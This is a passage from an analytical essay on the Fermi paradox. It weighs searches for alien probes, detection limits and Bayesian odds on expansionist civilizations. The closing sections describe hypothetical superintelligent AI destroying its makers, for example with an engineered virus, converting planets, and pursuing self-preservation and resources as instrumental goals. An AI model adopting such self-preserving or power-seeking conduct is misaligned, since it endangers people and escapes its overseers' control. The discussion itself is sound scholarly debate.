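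This matters for Tipler's argument because he expected probes to have arrived when the Earth had only single-celled life, more than 500 million years ago. Photographs of the lunar surface can reveal very little about dead machines from that time, but they are better evidence against recent arrivals or a machine that maintains itself.

A surface artifact must also have been working when it arrived. Lazio calculates that a 10-kilogram object entering the Solar System at 50 kilometres per second carries as much energy as about 3 tonnes of TNT. If it could not slow down, it would leave a crater and could be identified only by strange elements in the debris. A search for landers would therefore not find a dead probe that had drifted in from another star.

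In September 2026, Crawford proposed looking for microscopic alien debris in lunar soil. This would partly avoid the problem of age, since soil might preserve grains long after they fell. The search would need samples in a laboratory rather than photographs. Finding no such grains would not rule out a single intact probe on the Moon.

### Seeing an object and knowing what it is

In open space, the difficulty is often that astronomers see many objects but know very little about most of them. Lazio distinguishes detecting an object, or noticing that it is there, from identifying it as technology, and he illustrates the difference with two spacecraft that people had launched.

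Astronomers first classified 2020 SO as a near-Earth asteroid, but it was moving unusually slowly relative to the Earth. Somebody suggested it might be the upper stage of the rocket that launched Surveyor 2, a 1966 Moon mission. A team then measured its infrared spectrum, which had features matching a rocket stage of that type. Lazio notes that without the odd orbit, astronomers might have had no reason to take the spectrum. Spectra need a lot of telescope time, and most small bodies will never have one taken.

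Astronomers identified another supposed asteroid, 2001 DO47, within a week. Radar observations showed a sudden change in its path, which occurred because the object was NASA's Wind spacecraft and had fired its engines. With fewer observations, astronomers might have concluded that they were seeing two asteroids. In both cases they could also compare the object with records of human launches, which would not include an alien craft.

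Lazio's third case is a hypothetical, perfectly reflective probe about a kilometre across, perhaps carrying a solar sail. At 5 au from the Sun, near Jupiter's orbit, its brightness would be about magnitude 19.5, on a scale where higher numbers are fainter and five magnitudes mean a factor of 100. Astronomers could detect it fairly easily, since the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can see objects a few magnitudes fainter in a single observation. But the observatory's survey is projected to include more than 100,000 asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, and a point of light at magnitude 19.5 would not stand out among them.

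A probe 10 metres across, the size Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu had in mind, would reflect a ten-thousandth as much sunlight as Lazio's and be ten magnitudes fainter, far too faint for the observatory to detect. Radar is no substitute, because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that the most powerful planetary radar ever built, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, could have detected a reflective balloon 41 metres wide out to only 0.145 au, and only if the beam was pointing straight at it. A sphere of that radius has about a twenty-millionth of the volume in Freitas's count.

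In one of the few searches aimed at smaller objects, published in 1983, Freitas and Francisco Valdes photographed the regions around two of the Earth–Moon Lagrange points and found nothing. They reached magnitude 17 to 19 for a limited range of speeds. Freitas had calculated that detecting an object of 1 to 10 metres there would require reaching magnitude 18 to 19. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) counts only a handful of searches within the Solar System, and *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also finds few.

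Looking for oddities in existing surveys would cost less, but many oddities have natural causes. A NASA infrared telescope has found asteroids whose spectra do not fit their expected temperatures. An active probe giving off heat might look like this, but uncertainties in asteroid models can also explain the mismatch. Dark comets change their orbits without visibly releasing gas, and human spacecraft engines could produce the same accelerations. Lazio thinks dark comets are probably asteroids, but he wants astronomers to keep the possibility of a probe in mind when they study such objects.

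Heat could also reveal a working machine on a surface, even one too small to resolve. Lazio imagines a mine 30 metres across at 1,000 kelvin on an asteroid at 100 kelvin, seen in a pixel a kilometre wide, and estimates its contrast with the surroundings at about 1 per cent. He multiplies the ratio of temperatures by the ratio of areas, which works only at long wavelengths. Total heat output rises with the fourth power of temperature, so across all wavelengths the mine would give off about nine times as much heat as the rest of the pixel, making it a much better target than he suggests. A 10-metre probe at room temperature would still add less than 1 per cent to the pixel's heat output.

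An active probe might be detectable by its transmissions, which is one reason to point radio telescopes at objects from other stars. Astronomers have recognized three of these, most recently 3I/ATLAS, and all three appear to be natural. Silence from such an object would be weak evidence that it carried no transmitter. Lazio calculates that a probe with an antenna like Voyager's would send its signal into about 0.002 per cent of the sky at any moment. A larger antenna or a laser would produce an even narrower beam. If a radio beam did reach the Earth, a radio telescope could detect it easily. Sheikh and colleagues find that the Square Kilometre Array, now under construction, could pick up a Voyager-strength signal from almost a light-year away.

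## What hidden probes would and would not explain about expanding civilizations and AI

The 2012 paper does not mention AI and cites Hart only as a source for the Fermi paradox, but later authors used it to argue against him. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* relies on the 2012 paper, along with one by Freitas, to dismiss "Hart's claim". Henrique and colleagues attribute Hart's pessimism about spacefaring civilizations to the lack of confirmed remnants of their visits. They answer him with the 2012 paper's conclusion, though they acknowledge that it makes a search worthwhile but does not show that there is anything to find.

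### What remains of Hart's argument

The 2012 calculation undercuts Tipler's broad premise that there is no probe anywhere in the Solar System, but it barely affects Fact A. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu rate Earth as the best-searched place in the Solar System, and a probe could go unnoticed in the gaps in that search far more easily than a population of settlers could.

If a dead probe found on the Moon came from another star, Hart would have been wrong to think that humanity is probably the first civilization in the Galaxy. But the probe would also prove that machines can travel between the stars, which would weaken the physical explanations for Fact A and make the lack of settlers more puzzling. Hart would probably reply that the probe's makers, and every other civilization able to follow it, must have sent nothing more than probes. However, *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* suggests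 that an extinct species native to Earth, Venus or Mars is perhaps a likelier source of such a probe than a civilization from another star.

Hart required an explanation to apply to all civilizations at all times, and Freitas accepted in 1983 that mild motives, such as a preference for knowledge over territory, cannot meet that requirement. He answered that the most exploitative civilizations might destroy themselves before they could damage anyone else. That is possible, but it does not involve hidden probes. In their 2012 paper, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest that civilizations may expand too slowly to have arrived, or may have chosen not to make contact, and that in either case they could still have sent probes. Here too, the slow expansion or the restraint, rather than the probes, explains the absence of settlers.

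Freitas also conceded that if a civilization that consumes whole star systems had ever existed nearby, it would have broken up our planets for their materials and stripped the Sun of its fuel. Humanity's existence therefore rules out such civilizations in our neighbourhood, however little of the Solar System has been searched.

A civilization could still spread widely without doing anything so drastic. Freitas calculated that a self-replicating probe that made ten copies of itself, each weighing 10 million tonnes with its fuel, would use up an asteroid about 400 metres wide. Building a probe for every star in the Galaxy from Solar System material would have taken only about the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and he doubted that anyone could tell it was gone. Tipler's machines could therefore have come here, copied themselves and departed, leaving only some mining pits and small debris.

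### How much a fruitless search should change the odds

Expansionist civilizations are those that keep spreading to new star systems. How much our failure to find anything counts against them depends on what they would have left here. A worked example with invented starting numbers shows how large the differences are. Haqq-Misra might object to those numbers, since he told The Planetary Report that he doesn't like to assign likelihoods "until we have data."

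Suppose the odds are even that expansionist civilizations exist. If they do, there is a 90 per cent chance that they have reached the Solar System by now. Let m be the chance that we would have missed whatever they left. If they exist, the chance of our finding nothing is 0.1 + 0.9m, because either they never came or they came and we missed the evidence. If they do not exist, we are certain to find nothing. The probability that they exist, given that we have found nothing, is then

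(0.1 + 0.9m) / (1.1 + 0.9m).

| What they would have left here | Chance of missing it, m | Probability that they exist |
|---|---|---|
| One small probe, found with probability 0.001 | 0.999 | about 50% |
| 10,000 scattered objects, each found with probability 0.0002 | 0.135 | about 18% |
| Planets converted to other uses | 0 | about 9% |

Finding nothing barely changes the odds that expanding civilizations exist if they would have left only a single probe. If they would have converted the planets, the remaining 9 per cent is the chance that they exist but have not reached the Solar System. The figure for scattered objects is the least certain, because nobody knows how likely people are to find and recognize each one. If that chance were ten times smaller, finding nothing would lower the probability that they exist only to 46 per cent.

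### Nobody lives in a converted system

If a civilization had taken the Solar System apart before humans evolved, nobody would be here to notice. Because of this selection effect, every civilization that examines its home system will find it unconverted, however common conversion is elsewhere. The 9 per cent figure does not account for this, since it is calculated as if we could have found the planets converted.

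Opinions differ on how to allow for it. Suppose a Universe with expansionist civilizations has 100 systems like ours, 90 converted and ten intact, while a Universe without them has 100, all intact. If we could equally well be in any of the 110 intact systems, the chance that ours is one of the ten is 9 per cent, as before. One could instead ask what observers in each Universe should expect to see. All observers in both would see an intact system, so seeing one favours neither Universe, and the probability that ours has expansionist civilizations stays at 50 per cent.

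Freitas's concession holds on either view, because our existence shows that nobody has consumed this system. We may be able to infer much less from it about how many civilizations that consume planetary systems exist elsewhere. The selection effect does little to weaken the evidence from scattered objects, since people could live in a Solar System full of dead probes.

Distant space is a better place to look for conversion, because we could survive to see it. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled what we should expect to see there. They call civilizations that expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control "loud", and all others "quiet". In their model, loud civilizations (also called "grabby") start at random places and spread at a common speed until they meet one another. No civilization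 like ours can appear in a region that a loud one already controls. Hanson and colleagues fitted the model to the history of life on Earth and to the absence of such regions from our sky, and estimate that loud civilizations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the Universe.

We could fail to notice expanding civilizations if they spread at nearly the speed of light. If one started 100 million light-years away and expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, we could see it for 900 million years before it arrived. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, we would have only about a million years' warning. Most observers would then see no expanding civilizations, because any close enough to see would usually have reached them already. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion but weak evidence against fast expansion.

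The search for probes has little bearing on loud civilizations in this model, because they would not have reached us yet, but it matters more for quiet ones. Hanson and colleagues assume that loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, which last a million years on average. We should then expect even one other quiet civilization in the whole history of our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them ever become loud. Finding an interstellar probe on the Moon would be evidence that quiet civilizations are not so rare, and therefore that very few of them expand. Hanson and colleagues regard such low chances of expanding as a bad sign for humanity's future.

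### AI that destroys its makers

Hanson also coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter gives rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The filter may lie behind us, for example in the origin of life. If it lies ahead, something stops nearly all civilizations at about our stage, and some people have suggested that AI is what stops them.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that AI cannot explain why we see no alien civilizations. UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", a system far more intelligent than its makers whose goals conflict with their survival. The post reasons that after destroying its makers, such a system would spread through space in pursuit of its goals and be as visible as any other expansionist civilization, yet we see no such systems.

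Suppose that 100 civilizations close enough to have reached us developed as far as we have, and that each had a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed by an AI that then spread. The chance that none produced such an AI is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Either there were far fewer civilizations or this kind of AI is much less likely. As the post acknowledges, the argument doesn't show that AI is safe for humans, because intelligent life could be extremely rare and still face a high risk from AI wherever it arises.

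The incomplete search of the Solar System does little to weaken this argument, whose supporters have in mind an AI that would use all the matter it could reach, including the Earth. Gaps in the photographs of the Moon could not hide such an AI. They would matter only if the AI sent out small probes and left the planets alone.

The selection effect is a more serious objection. A reader of the post calculated that an AI crossing the Galaxy at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from its departure, so hardly anyone would see it coming. Another replied that if such AIs were common, they would have overrun the Galaxy long ago, and most civilizations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. This reply is good if there were many civilizations in our own Galaxy, but weaker if loud civilizations are as rare as Hanson and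 colleagues suppose, with each eventually controlling at least 100,000 galaxies.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, defends the view that the post rejects. He argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets, so civilizations face its dangers while still confined to one. He estimates that they last only 100 to 200 years after they start communicating by radio. On his optimistic assumptions, a new one appears in the Galaxy about once a century, so only one or two exist at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

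Garrett's filter does not explain the lack of settlers nearly as well. If one civilization arose per century, the Galaxy would have produced about 100 million in its 10-billion-year history. If even one in a million had survived and begun to spread, there would have been 100 expansionist civilizations, each with a chance of reaching us. The filter therefore has to stop almost every civilization, which is the same demand Hart made of sociological explanations.

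Garrett's account also has to explain why the AI itself would not spread through the Galaxy. Garrett describes how AI-controlled weapons could start a nuclear war that destroyed a civilization and its AI together. But he also describes a superintelligent AI killing its makers with an engineered virus, and that AI would still exist afterwards. He grants that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, objects that if an AI drove its makers to extinction, it would become their successor, leaving the Fermi paradox unresolved. This is a strong objection to Garrett's account unless nearly every civilization destroys itself before its AI can survive alone.

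Garrett's hypothesis is compatible with dead probes in the Solar System but doesn't depend on them. NASA has five spacecraft leaving the Solar System, as Lazio notes. A civilization that lasted only 200 years could launch a few too. Crawford points out that searches for artifacts can find evidence from any time in the Solar System's history, so the makers need not be alive now. But a probe would have to slow down to stay here, and a simple one would probably fly straight through.

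### AI that spreads quietly or stays at home

Other writers suggest that AI survives but does not spread conspicuously. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that natural selection favours aggression in living things but will not govern how machines evolve. Intelligent machines therefore "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

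Hart's earlier objection about contemplative civilizations also applies to machines, since some might expand even if expansion isn't inevitable. Hanson and colleagues add that the few that did would have a disproportionate effect because they would occupy most of the territory. Natural selection could also return among machines that copy themselves with small differences, since those more inclined to spread would leave more copies. Rees and Livio recommend looking for alien artifacts in the Solar System, but finding one would only show that some civilization had sent a probe, not why all the others did not expand.

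Garrett has since moved towards a similar position. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), he proposes that civilizations may be common and long-lived but soon adopt technologies that we cannot detect. He assumes that a technology improves a million-fold between first becoming detectable to us and becoming undetectable. This takes about 100 years if its capability doubles every five years, or about 20 if it doubles every year. His proposal could explain why radio telescopes have found nothing, but a dismantled planet would be obvious however advanced the technology used. Small probes could go unnoticed, so an incomplete search helps Garrett's explanation only if these civilizations also don't dismantle planets.

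In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that advanced AI would expand, but quietly. By "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" he means industry beyond the home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from living beings. He is answering the astrophysicist Sergei Popov, who proposed in 2026 that rational AI would see no point in expanding across the Galaxy for prestige. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks a rational AI would still want backups of its knowledge around other stars, in case of a disaster at home.

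He argues that these would take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth's orbit could gather within hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 target systems he counts within 100 light-years. He concludes that backups are worthwhile whenever pV > c, where p is the probability of a disaster that would destroy the civilization, V is the value it places on survival, and c is the cost of the programme. This condition leaves out the chance that a backup works. If that chance is s, the condition should be psV > c, and s could be very small for a 10-kilogram machine that has to stop at another star and operate there for millions of years.

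Ivliev concludes from this that no old civilization capable of such expansion arose close enough to reach us. He treats the lack of any known artifact as informative "independently of whether expansion is loud or quiet." This is a mistake, because he expects small, inactive objects, perhaps one per star system, and in the 2012 calculation's worked example, failing to find a single small probe barely changed the odds.

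Ivliev considers the possibility that probes are here but undetected, and replies that it is simpler to suppose nobody came, because otherwise every old civilization would have to keep its probes below the limits of detection and avoid using resources on a large scale. That is a reasonable reply to someone who expects conspicuous expansion. But he has also argued that AI would have good reasons to use small machines, few resources and little power, and civilizations that did so would go unnoticed without having to coordinate or hide. The unsearched space helps his argument more than the other AI arguments considered here, because the quiet expansion he describes could already have reached us. If expansion is that quiet, though, he loses much of his reason for thinking that it hasn't. Ivliev says that a failure to find artifacts in carefully surveyed places would be a more direct test.

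### Visitors who hide on purpose

Lane goes further and argues that scientists should take seriously the possibility that an extraterrestrial civilization is active on Earth today, which would make Fact A false. He starts from the idea, also common in work on AI risk, that almost any rational agent will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it achieve whatever final goals it has. He reasons that an old civilization would therefore send hidden, self-replicating probes to watch for possible rivals and collect information. It would destroy a rival only when the danger the rival posed outweighed the value of the information it supplied, so on his account we are still here because we are not yet dangerous.

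This meets one of Hart's demands, because Lane needs only one early civilization to behave this way. It could destroy the others or frighten them into hiding. His argument about resources is weaker. He argues that advanced civilizations can make any material goods at home more cheaply than they can bring them from another star, so information is the only resource worth travelling for. But a self-replicating machine can use matter and energy where it finds them, and an AI that wanted more computing power would have a reason to do so. The same goals could therefore lead an AI to convert the planets as easily as to observe in secret.

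The 2012 paper does not support Lane, because it sets deliberate concealment aside as untestable. A machine able to escape notice on Earth could do the same on a perfectly mapped Moon, so the amount of unsearched space makes no difference. Lane predicts that astronomers searching for other civilizations are unlikely to find any, but they would also find none if none existed.
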